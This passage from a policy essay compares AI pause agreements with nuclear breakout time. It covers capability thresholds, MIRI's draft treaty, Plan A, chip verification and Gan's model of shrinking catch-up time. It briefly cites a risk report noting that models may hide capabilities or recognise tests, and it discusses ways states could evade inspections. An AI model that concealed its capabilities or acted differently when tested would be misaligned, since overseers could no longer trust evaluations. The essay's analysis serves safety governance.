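| Growth during a seven-month lag | 3.6 times | 13 times |

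If the pace of progress doubles, a buffer set in compute stays the same size, but developers cross it in half the time. A rule that sets tests by the calendar allows more growth between them. At the slower pace, a company that tested every six months would see threefold growth between tests, well within a sixfold buffer. At the faster pace it would see ninefold growth, and a model could go from below the warning line to past the danger threshold without being tested in between. The company would have to test twice as often to get the same protection.

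Responses do not speed up when AI progress does. Heinonen's rule for Iran was that breakout time must be long enough to detect a breach and act on it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later. If a government then needed half a year to pass a law, it would be responding to a situation nearly ten months old. At double the pace, AI would advance as much in that time as it previously did in almost twenty months.

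An AI model that helps with research speeds up the work on its successor, so the last part of the path to a dangerous capability may take much less time than the first. Iran's case had only a weak version of this problem, because a stock of enriched uranium shortens the work that remains but does not make the centrifuges spin faster.

### No equivalent of 25 kg

The IAEA's 25 kg threshold partly reflects convention and budgets, but an inspector and an Iranian technician who weigh the same cylinder will get the same result. AI has no comparable quantity, because whether a model can replace a research team depends on the tools it has, the people who use it, and what counts as replacement.

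The dispute over Anthropic's threshold shows how far informed people can differ about a written definition. METR calculated from the unredacted version of Anthropic's August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the required two, but the uncertainty ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the estimate could not settle whether the threshold had been met. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not met it by July. On 6 November Cotra thought that it had. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold, and on 10 November it declared the threshold met. Zinner points out that Anthropic's two statements are compatible, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading, but an inspector enforcing a limit would need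 to know which one counted.

Training compute is easier to count, and a limit on it looks more like a limit on uranium. But the same amount of compute can do more as algorithms improve. In Anthropic's example, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If the same happened with uranium, the amount needed for a bomb would fall from 25 kg to about 8 kg in one year and to under 3 kg in two.

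Forecasts of full automation are closer in form to a breakout time, since they run from today to a defined end. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define that end as a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds in August of reaching it before 2029. After METR's assessment, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They changed their minds mainly because of a report whose best evidence they could not see, whereas inspectors had measured the uranium that cut Iran's breakout time by months within a single winter.

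### What the tests miss

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. By March 2026 the test's tasks were nearly too easy to measure models' limits. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

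Models may also be able to do more than they show. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and might change suddenly in capability as they grow. Most of these errors would make a model seem less dangerous than it is. Analysts of Iran's nuclear programme published worst-case estimates that assumed almost everything would go well for Iran. A capability test shows only what the testers managed to get out of a model, so its result is closer to a best case unless somebody adds a margin for what they missed.

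Outsiders also cannot test a model they have not been given. The estimate of 1.9 depends partly on unreleased models, and Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could still have attributed the apparent acceleration to a single jump. Anthropic's rules cover some of its internal models, but its 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis starts only when the company decides that a model poses significantly greater risks.

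### When someone copies the weights

All these measures assume that a developer has to do the work itself. A thief who copies a leading model's weights skips the training, so a lag of seven months can shrink to the time it takes to move the files and find enough chips to run them. Inspectors hope to detect uranium theft by noticing that material is missing, but a stocktake would not reveal copied weights because the owner still has the originals.

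Publishing a model's weights has the same effect for everyone at once, and nobody can reverse it. If the best open-weight models are six to eight months behind the frontier, any group with the chips to run them is at most that far behind too, even if it could not have built them itself. With that lag, a dangerous capability that only one company has today could be free to download within a year.

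Any estimate of warning time therefore depends as much on security as on the number of chips. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, to keep out even well-resourced attackers. This is one of the recommendations Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. It plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, but has set no date by which its model weights must be safe from theft by a state.

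## AI agreements designed around warning time, 2025–2026

A company can test its own models to see how near they are to a dangerous capability. A government assessing a rival country's models needs something it can count from outside, and most people who have drafted AI agreements propose counting chips. The comparison between chips and uranium comes largely from two earlier works. In a 2023 study, Mauricio Baker looked to nuclear arms control for lessons about verification that could apply to AI. In 2024, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects made in very few factories, while anyone can copy data and algorithms.

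### A training limit and a cap on unmonitored chips

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a complete draft treaty. MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, to threaten human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

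The draft sets its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform when they train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

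Developers had already exceeded these limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training, so they set low compute limits instead.

The draft also controls the chips, which it measures in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters, list them and move them if necessary. After that, they would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

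In the draft, "breakout" means an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. Gathering the chips in known places makes them easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable. The coalition could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that a country could not stockpile them, withdraw from the agreement and quickly build superintelligence. The JCPOA's 300 kg cap on uranium gas had much the same purpose.

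The draft leaves existing chips in use, so a country that decided to break out could do it fast. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that scrapping the chips and the factories would be safer, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and rely on strong verification and the will to enforce the rules.

### How long the limit takes to reach

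The time needed for a training run has the same form as the breakout calculation, with FLOP in place of separative work. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, 16 of them reach the limit in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about five years. A data centre with 100,000 chips takes about seven hours.

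Scher and colleagues estimate two years for the 16 chips. They assume 50% use and a less precise number format, in which an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second. As with the IR-1 centrifuge, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed output per machine.

The table sets these times, at 40% use, beside their judgement of how hard it would be to find clusters of each size.

| Chips | Chance of finding them | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
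|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very hard to hide | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Intelligence services can probably find them | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days |
| 100 | Hard to find | 9½ months |
| 16 | Allowed without monitoring | 5 years |

The third and fourth rows are worrying because a few hundred chips in an ordinary building might escape notice, and 300 of them would pass the limit in about three months. These figures are more like the time Iran would have needed to exceed its uranium cap than the time to produce enough for a bomb, since a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP isn't a superintelligence. But they show how much time inspectors would have to catch the first serious breach.

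A cheat could also improve an existing model, since many models above the limit are free to download. This is like starting from enriched rather than natural uranium, so the draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training. At 40% utilization, 16 unmonitored chips would reach that limit in six months.

All of these times shrink as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. The next table applies that trend to a model that would take 10²⁴ FLOP today.

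| Years of progress | FLOP needed | 16 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 7 hours |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months | 2.3 hours |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 6.6 months | 46 minutes |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 2.2 months | 15 minutes |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 22 days | 5 minutes |

After four years, the run is close to the size that the draft lets anyone carry out unmonitored. At this rate, someone with 16 chips would even finish sooner by waiting. They would need five years if they started today, but would finish two and a half years from now if they first waited eighteen months for better algorithms.

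The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable, which is its most contentious provision. Coalition members would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and allow only approved techniques in large training runs. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They dislike the ban but see no alternative, partly because progress can come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. This part of the draft has no real counterpart in the JCPOA, which limited tests of better centrifuges but did not stop Iranian engineers from thinking about how to design them. Developing a better algorithm may take only a few people and a modest number of chips, without the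 building and uranium that a centrifuge test requires.

### Plan A: keep going, but reversibly

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Daniel Kokotajlo leads, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation written as a story in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise its four principles: buy time, make all AI research public, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep progress reversible.

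Plan A would slow AI progress rather than halt it, as MIRI's draft would, and then pause it in the mid-2030s, when AI would be about as capable as the best human experts. Until then, most of the improvement would come from adding chips, because governments can count chips and, if necessary, destroy them.

Each country would declare its chips and let the other inspect them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, reports an estimate that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% and used them all for a secret project, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

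The project's forecasters estimate elsewhere that ten times as much computing power makes a self-accelerating burst of AI progress about five times as fast. By the same rule, a project with 1.5% of the chips would take about 19 years to do a year's work. The secret project could shorten this by using the algorithms that everyone else had to publish, so "more than a decade" is plausible. That estimate depends heavily on the rule holding for small projects, which nobody has tested.

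Kokotajlo defends the estimate in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He and his co-authors considered a case in which the Chinese government hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric dam. He argues that anyone who thinks a hidden project like this could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's far larger data centres to do it in a few months, and should be more alarmed about having no deal. That is a good argument for trying to slow down, but it does not make the deal safe, because Plan A would also fail if small projects can move that fast.

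The 98.5% figure would also be hard to meet. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. The range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about two thirds of the total that the median implies. Inspectors with sales records and the Chinese government's help would do much better than outside researchers, but they would have to reduce the uncertainty enormously, and they could not rely on that help if the government itself was hiding chips.

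### Faster if the deal fails

Plan A makes superintelligence slower to build in secret but faster to build openly. Two countries that were a year from superintelligence when they signed would be much closer if the deal collapsed after they had spent several years building data centres. Kokotajlo suggests that a year in 2029 might become about a month by 2033. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, applies the rule above and gets shorter times. It assumes that computing power grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040.

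| Deal collapses in | Computing power | Speed of a dash | What would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | A year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

Plan A addresses this problem through the principle of reversibility. It proposes that each country be able to destroy the other's new data centres, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. The United States might also build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's data centres without attacking its rival's home territory. Iran worked on a similar principle when it shipped its uranium abroad, since a state cannot quickly use a stock it does not hold.

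Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already proposed deterrence by sabotage, in which states would disrupt any rival's attempt to use AI to gain dominance. Under Plan A, states would build the means of sabotage into the agreement and try to limit the violence.

Forethought doubts that this would work in time. Heinonen allowed up to two weeks for inspectors to notice even an open Iranian breach, which is as long as the whole dash would take in 2033. A government planning to cheat could also copy its models out of the data centres before losing them. On detection, Kokotajlo replies that companies would publish their research logs as they worked, so rival firms and governments could spot a dangerous project almost at once. This would be far quicker than monthly visits by auditors if the logs were complete, but a cheat would have a strong reason to tamper with them.

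Forethought is most concerned that nobody would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from striking first. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres, because it would expect to lose its own, and most of both economies might by then depend on data centres. Kokotajlo says the damage should be great enough that nobody uses the threat in a quarrel over tariffs, but that a government would accept it to prevent something worse. This is convincing if both governments see the same danger. But Kokotajlo accepts that the threat might not be credible in his own example, a company testing a risky new way for AI to learn on the job, and that Washington might have to fall back on tariffs.

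Forethought suggests, as one possible remedy, letting automated systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy.

Its more practical suggestion is to stop adding chips and let algorithms improve slowly, at least at first. Governments could add chips later if they changed their minds, but if they started by adding chips, they would have to scrap valuable data centres to change course. The drawback is that better algorithms, unlike chips, leak to secret projects.

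### Four months' notice to leave

Finke focuses on how an agreement would end rather than on its limits. The proposed agreement between China and the NATO countries would last five years, but a country could leave early, in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously well behind, gets enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free to respond before it catches up. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre was 12 months, but one developer had completed a frontier facility in about four, so Finke takes four as the safe figure. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods shorter than four months. The New START nuclear treaty required three months'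 notice, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years'.

This is one of the few figures in the field with a published derivation, which the JCPOA's one-year target never had. But the scenario only sets the longest time a member could safely wait before leaving. The other members need to know how much warning they would get, and four months may be very short for them. A country that already had 100,000 chips could use its notice period to prepare and then exceed MIRI's training limit on the day it was free to leave.

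The figure is also based on a high limit, roughly what one large American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run. Under MIRI's much lower limit, the outside country would not need to build such a large facility, because 1,000 chips could reach the limit in a month. Finke acknowledges that construction times could fall if smaller facilities were enough, and would leave out the withdrawal clause if no capable country remained outside the agreement.

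### Asking for two to three years

A proposal posted online in September 2026, ahead of a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, is openly modeled on the JCPOA. It would limit AI so that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from the permitted models to dangerous ones. "Dangerous" models are those that can carry out their own research without people or help someone make a biological weapon.

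The author asks for more than the JCPOA's one year because AI progress is harder to predict than enrichment. An estimate of three years might turn out to be one, which would still leave time to act, whereas an estimate of one year might turn out to be four months. The author admits that a minimum of one year is somewhat arbitrary, but points out that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year.

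As in the JCPOA, negotiators could trade one limit against another. They might allow a more capable model in exchange for fewer chips, much as Einhorn's combinations allowed more centrifuges with less uranium. The authority overseeing the agreement could also tighten the limits later. If somebody leaked a better algorithm, the authority could order developers to delete their best model and return to the previous one. The JCPOA had a small version of this, since its centrifuge cap also covered improvements in the IR-1's output.

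The target of two to three years' warning is very ambitious. The author thinks AI is only one to two years from doing its own research, so meeting the target would mean deleting some existing models. Deletion would gain limited time, because anyone could still download models that were then only six to eight months behind the most advanced. If that lag is a fair guide to the time gained, deleting every model more advanced than these would give 18 to 32 months of warning in total. Any further time would have to come from strict limits on chips. A company that had broken no rule might also have to delete a product worth billions because an outsider had published a paper. That is a lot to expect governments to accept, given that they could not agree on a few hundred kilograms of uranium.

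### How far chips resemble uranium

The supply of AI chips is easier to control than the supply of centrifuges. Iran made its own centrifuges in small workshops and moved the work from Karaj to Isfahan within months. By contrast, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three firms make most of the specialized memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues caution that China is developing its own supply chain, so this advantage may not last.

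It also applies only to new chips. Iran had never made weapon-grade uranium when it signed the JCPOA, and inspectors knew where its declared stock was. The countries that would sign an AI agreement already own millions of chips, many in places that no foreign government has verified. Monitoring every chip factory from now on would not reveal a data centre filled last year. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger depends on how many chips stay hidden, regardless of how many new ones are controlled, so their draft begins with a search for old ones.

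Unlike uranium, AI speeds up its own development, so a limit set just below the dangerous level would give little warning. A country could also hand over every declared chip while keeping a copy of its best model on a few disks. To address this, MIRI's draft limits further training of existing models, and Plan A keeps model weights in secure data centres with connections so slow that copying them out would take decades.

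The political difference is even larger. In 2015, six powers placed limits on Iran, which was much weaker than any of them. In an AI agreement, the United States and China would be limiting themselves, and no stronger country could make them comply. MIRI's draft gives each of them a veto over the coalition's technical body, whereas under the Iran deal's snapback provision, a veto would restore sanctions rather than block them.

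The proposers reply that the leading powers have their own reasons to sign. Kokotajlo argues that a nuclear arsenal rarely endangers the country that owns it, whereas a government could lose control of its own AI, or a president or chief executive could use it to take over the country. China would gain access to American algorithms, and the United States could ask for a guaranteed lead in chips in return. Forethought considers that exchange a serious drawback, since China would be in a much stronger position if the deal collapsed and a race began. Plan A puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

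The United States soon left the JCPOA, and Astral Codex Ten cites that deal's short life as a reason to finish the necessary safety research within a decade or two, before an AI agreement can fall apart. Researchers at MIRI think the research could take longer, so they would accept a longer halt and the greater risk that somebody abandons it.

### What inspectors could verify

Inspectors could begin with simple methods, visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras, as the IAEA did with centrifuges at Natanz. If they could not tell what a group of chips was doing, MIRI's draft would have their owner switch them off, and it is much easier to check that chips are off than what they are calculating.

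The difficult part is monitoring chips that stay switched on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The paper concludes that states could eventually have confidence in such a system, but that a determined state could probably get round the technical methods until engineers have developed them much further. The human methods are nearly ready, though nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal team.

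Their study covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would reach about four times the limit in MIRI's draft, so a system that caught every project of that size could still miss a serious breach. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that a cheater could spread one training run across several smaller sites, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres too. They suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips so that the chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently train a model together.

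Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, but physical access could often substitute for missing technology. Astral Codex Ten estimates a wait of one to two years for the monitoring equipment in Plan A, while MIRI's draft cites two to five years for chips secure enough to report on themselves. If governments signed an agreement before this technology was ready, inspectors would at first have to rely mostly on visits, cameras and informants, and those governments would have to let foreign officials into their own most valuable data centres.

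## A model of how warning time shrinks during an AI pause

Inspectors who depend on visits and informants might take months to find a secret AI project. Whether that is soon enough depends on how fast the cheating country can move. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how that speed changes during a pause.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines two countries that agree to stop improving their AI models for three years while continuing safety research. The model measures capability on a scale from 0 (AI that fully automates software engineering) to 1 (AI that beats the best human experts at virtually every mental task). When the pause begins, the leader is at 0 and the follower is six months behind. The equivalent of breakout time is catch-up time, the number of months the follower would need to reach the level of the leader's paused models if it secretly resumed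 work.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up the leader's methods, for instance by training on its models' answers. In the simplest version of the model, research adds a fixed amount *a* each month and diffusion closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G*:

$$\text{follower's speed} = a + \delta G$$

While the leader keeps moving, the follower keeps pace and the gap stays the same. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less and less left to copy, until the follower has only its own research. Starting from a gap of G₀, it catches up after

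$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\,\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

Suppose the follower is six months behind and gets 80% of its progress from diffusion. At first it closes a sixth of the original gap each month, but it then slows down. After six months, 31% of the gap remains, and closing that takes another six months.

The twelve months are an input to the model. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) put the American lead over China at four to eight months and guessed that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan assumed a six-month lead and a year to catch up, then calculated how much diffusion those figures imply. A four-month lead would require diffusion to supply 94% of the follower's progress and an eight-month lead 58%, but nobody has measured the real share.

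The full version lets research speed up as computing power grows and models improve:

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a_B\,e^{\gamma t}\,\frac{\phi(F_B)}{\phi(0)} + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The factor containing γ is the gain from extra compute, and φ measures how productive research is with models of a given capability. When Gan fits this version to the same six and twelve months, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

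### The same gap takes less time to close

If the follower breaks the agreement, the leader will still be ahead when it restarts only if

$$\text{detection delay} + \text{response delay} < \text{catch-up time}$$

or if the pause was due to end before then anyway. Heinonen's rule for Iran had the same form, with breakout time on the right.

The agreement in the model stops both countries from using their chips to improve AI, but not from buying more. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the follower's research capacity doubles every year. The follower doesn't use that capacity while it complies, but the later it breaks out, the faster it crosses the same gap.

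Doubling *a* in the simple formula cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8.2, and quadrupling it cuts it to 5.1. The full equation gives 8.61 months after one year of pause and 5.74 after two. Anyone comparing the two countries' models would have seen no change. A standard set at the start, such as catching any breach within a year, would become too lax. If the follower cheated at month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the standard, but the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

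Breakout time under the JCPOA was due to shrink because the deal's limits expired on known dates. In Gan's model, warning time shrinks even though every limit stays in place, similar to how breakout time would shrink if a deal capped Iran's uranium but let it keep building centrifuges.

### When inspections cost more than the deal is worth

A shorter catch-up time calls for more intensive inspections, which somebody has to pay for. Gan models this as a game in which each country assigns a value to each of four outcomes.

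| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over what follows is worth 4, split equally unless one country breaks out successfully. Gan calculates each value by adding these, multiplying the sum by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe (an irreversible loss of human control over AI), and subtracting the costs of developing AI or of waiting. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. If both pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

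Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. Inspections change this by giving a cheat some chance of being caught. If inspectors would on average make *m* findings a month, the chance that they catch a breakout within a response window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). The rival then restarts, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

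$$e^{-mw}(3.2 - 1.0) \le 2.5 - 1.0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad mw \ge 0.383$$

Each country loses 27*m* to the inspections and gains 1.5 from the agreement, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months. With no response delay, the window equals the catch-up time, which falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Value of the agreement after paying for inspections |
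|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

By month 24 inspections could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for them.

Deterrence in this sense gives very little assurance. At the start of the pause, the cheapest inspections that deter a breakout have only a 32% chance of catching one in time. They deter it because, at those odds, breaking out is worth no more to the cheat than complying. A government that wanted a 90% chance would need about six times as many findings a month. Even on the first day, neither country would agree to pay for that unless the cost of each unit of monitoring fell from 27 to below 8.

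### What moves the date

| Change to the model | Catch-up time needed (months) | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 3.45 | Month 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | 13.79 | Never starts |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 7.89 | Month 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | Month 10.9 |
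| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 | Month 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | 8.94 | Month 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 | Never starts |

Doubling the cost rules out an agreement because even the initial 12-month window is too short. Halving it sustains the agreement until month 31.8, after which a breakout could no longer succeed before the pause's scheduled end.

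In the safety research row, the agreement also commits the follower to build up safety knowledge as fast as the leader, rather than at half the leader's rate as in the baseline, and inspectors verify this. A safer pause gives both countries more to lose by cheating, so they will accept higher costs to protect it. In Gan's simulation, matching the leader cuts the risk remaining after a 36-month pause by 32%. Applying that cut to the game's 10% risk gives 6.8%, and the agreement lasts to month 25.5. The size of the extension is only illustrative, since it applies a simulated percentage to a number that Gan chose. Checking the safety work would also add to the cost of monitoring, and the extension disappears if that cost rises by more than 27%.

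The last row is the most discouraging for an agreement between near equals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader does not depend on copying, so it does not slow down as it closes the gap. At the start of the pause it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of inspections would let an agreement begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

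If the two countries are also equal in capability, a country that cheats is ahead from the first day, so the window as defined so far is zero. Gan then asks how big a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead is the progress a full-speed programme makes in its first twelve months, the agreement holds until month 12.4, but if six months' progress is enough, the agreement never starts.

### Where the numbers come from

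A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), describes the scenario behind the model and separates borrowed judgements from illustrative and fitted values, a distinction that is also useful here.

| Taken from the AI Futures Project | Chosen by Gan | Fitted to the other two columns |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of 4–8 months, of which Gan uses 6 | Compute doubles every six months | Follower's own research speed |
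| About 12 months to catch a halted leader | Research speed rises with the square root of compute | Diffusion rate |
| 18 months from capability 0 to 1 at full speed | The values and risks in the game | Productivity of safety research |
| 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed, about 40% under strict regulation | Cost of inspections, a 36-month pause and a fixed 12-month window for a breakout by the leader | |

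The speed of AI progress has little effect on catch-up time or how long the agreement lasts. If progress from 0 to 1 takes 36 months instead of 18, and Gan refits the model, catch-up time after two years is 5.80 months and the agreement lasts to month 19.1. But the agreement's benefits are smaller when progress is slower. A 36-month pause then leaves a 10.3% risk of catastrophe instead of 2.3%, mostly from the follower's less careful programme.

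The risks that governments expect matter far more. The game's risks of 10% and 40% are less extreme than those in the model's own simulation, where a full pause leaves a 2.3% risk and a race leaves 80%. With the simulation's numbers, the leader would at first rather let a cheat get ahead than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, the countries have less to gain from pausing and the agreement fails almost at once. Gan says that month 18.9 is not an estimate of how long a treaty would last, and it shouldn't be quoted as one because it changes so much with the assumed risks.

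The fitted follower also looks weak. Its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's, which corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. According to Forethought, China starts the Plan A scenario with 8% of the world's AI compute and the United States with 80%. By the square-root rule, a tenth of the leader's compute should give about 32% of its research speed. Gan tries followers at 27% and 42%, with diffusion reduced so that they remain six months behind. At the start, they would need 9.1 and 7.6 months to catch up, and the agreement lasts only until month 8.0 and month 2.5, respectively. Either China would use its chips much less productively than the United States, or a year overestimates the catch-up time.

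The game treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, and that assumption works in the opposite direction. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But it then has nobody to copy, and the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach 1, the top of the scale, at month 39.6. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack or coerce its rival.

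The case for a long pause also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries. Under that assumption, a 24-month pause in Gan's simulation cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to about 7%. If the follower's programme keeps adding risk until it finishes too, the risk with the same pause is 79%.

### If the agreement also capped chips

The six-month doubling extends a trend since the early 2010s in the compute used to train individual models, and doesn't measure how fast countries add chips. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, well below the fourfold annual growth that Gan assumes. This figure covers sales rather than the installed stock, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too.

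An agreement could also limit growth during a pause. The table shows solutions to Gan's equation for different growth rates, starting the day the pause begins. The follower's other parameters keep their fitted values. Forethought quotes the Plan A rates from the plan's supplement. Dates after about month 29 apply only if the pause lasts longer than three years.

| Yearly growth in compute | Catch-up time at the start (months) | After one year | After two years | Falls to 6.89 months |
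|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times (Plan A, 2030–2033) | 11.6 | 7.9 | 4.9 | Month 16 |
| 4 times (Gan's assumption) | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 | Month 19 |
| 2.5 times (recent chip sales) | 12.9 | 10.3 | 8.0 | Month 31 |
| 2 times (Plan A's upper rate, 2034–2040) | 13.3 | 11.3 | 9.4 | Month 42 |
| None | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 | Never |

If compute doesn't grow, warning time stops shrinking, and the follower needs about 15 months to catch up whenever it cheats. Even a cap that let compute double every year would more than double how long the agreement lasts. This supports Forethought's suggestion to stop adding chips, at least at first. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* accepts that the plan would be easier to enforce if it limited compute instead of algorithms. *AI breakout time*, the September 2026 proposal modelled on the JCPOA, would go further and cut the permitted number of chips if somebody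 published a model above the agreed level.

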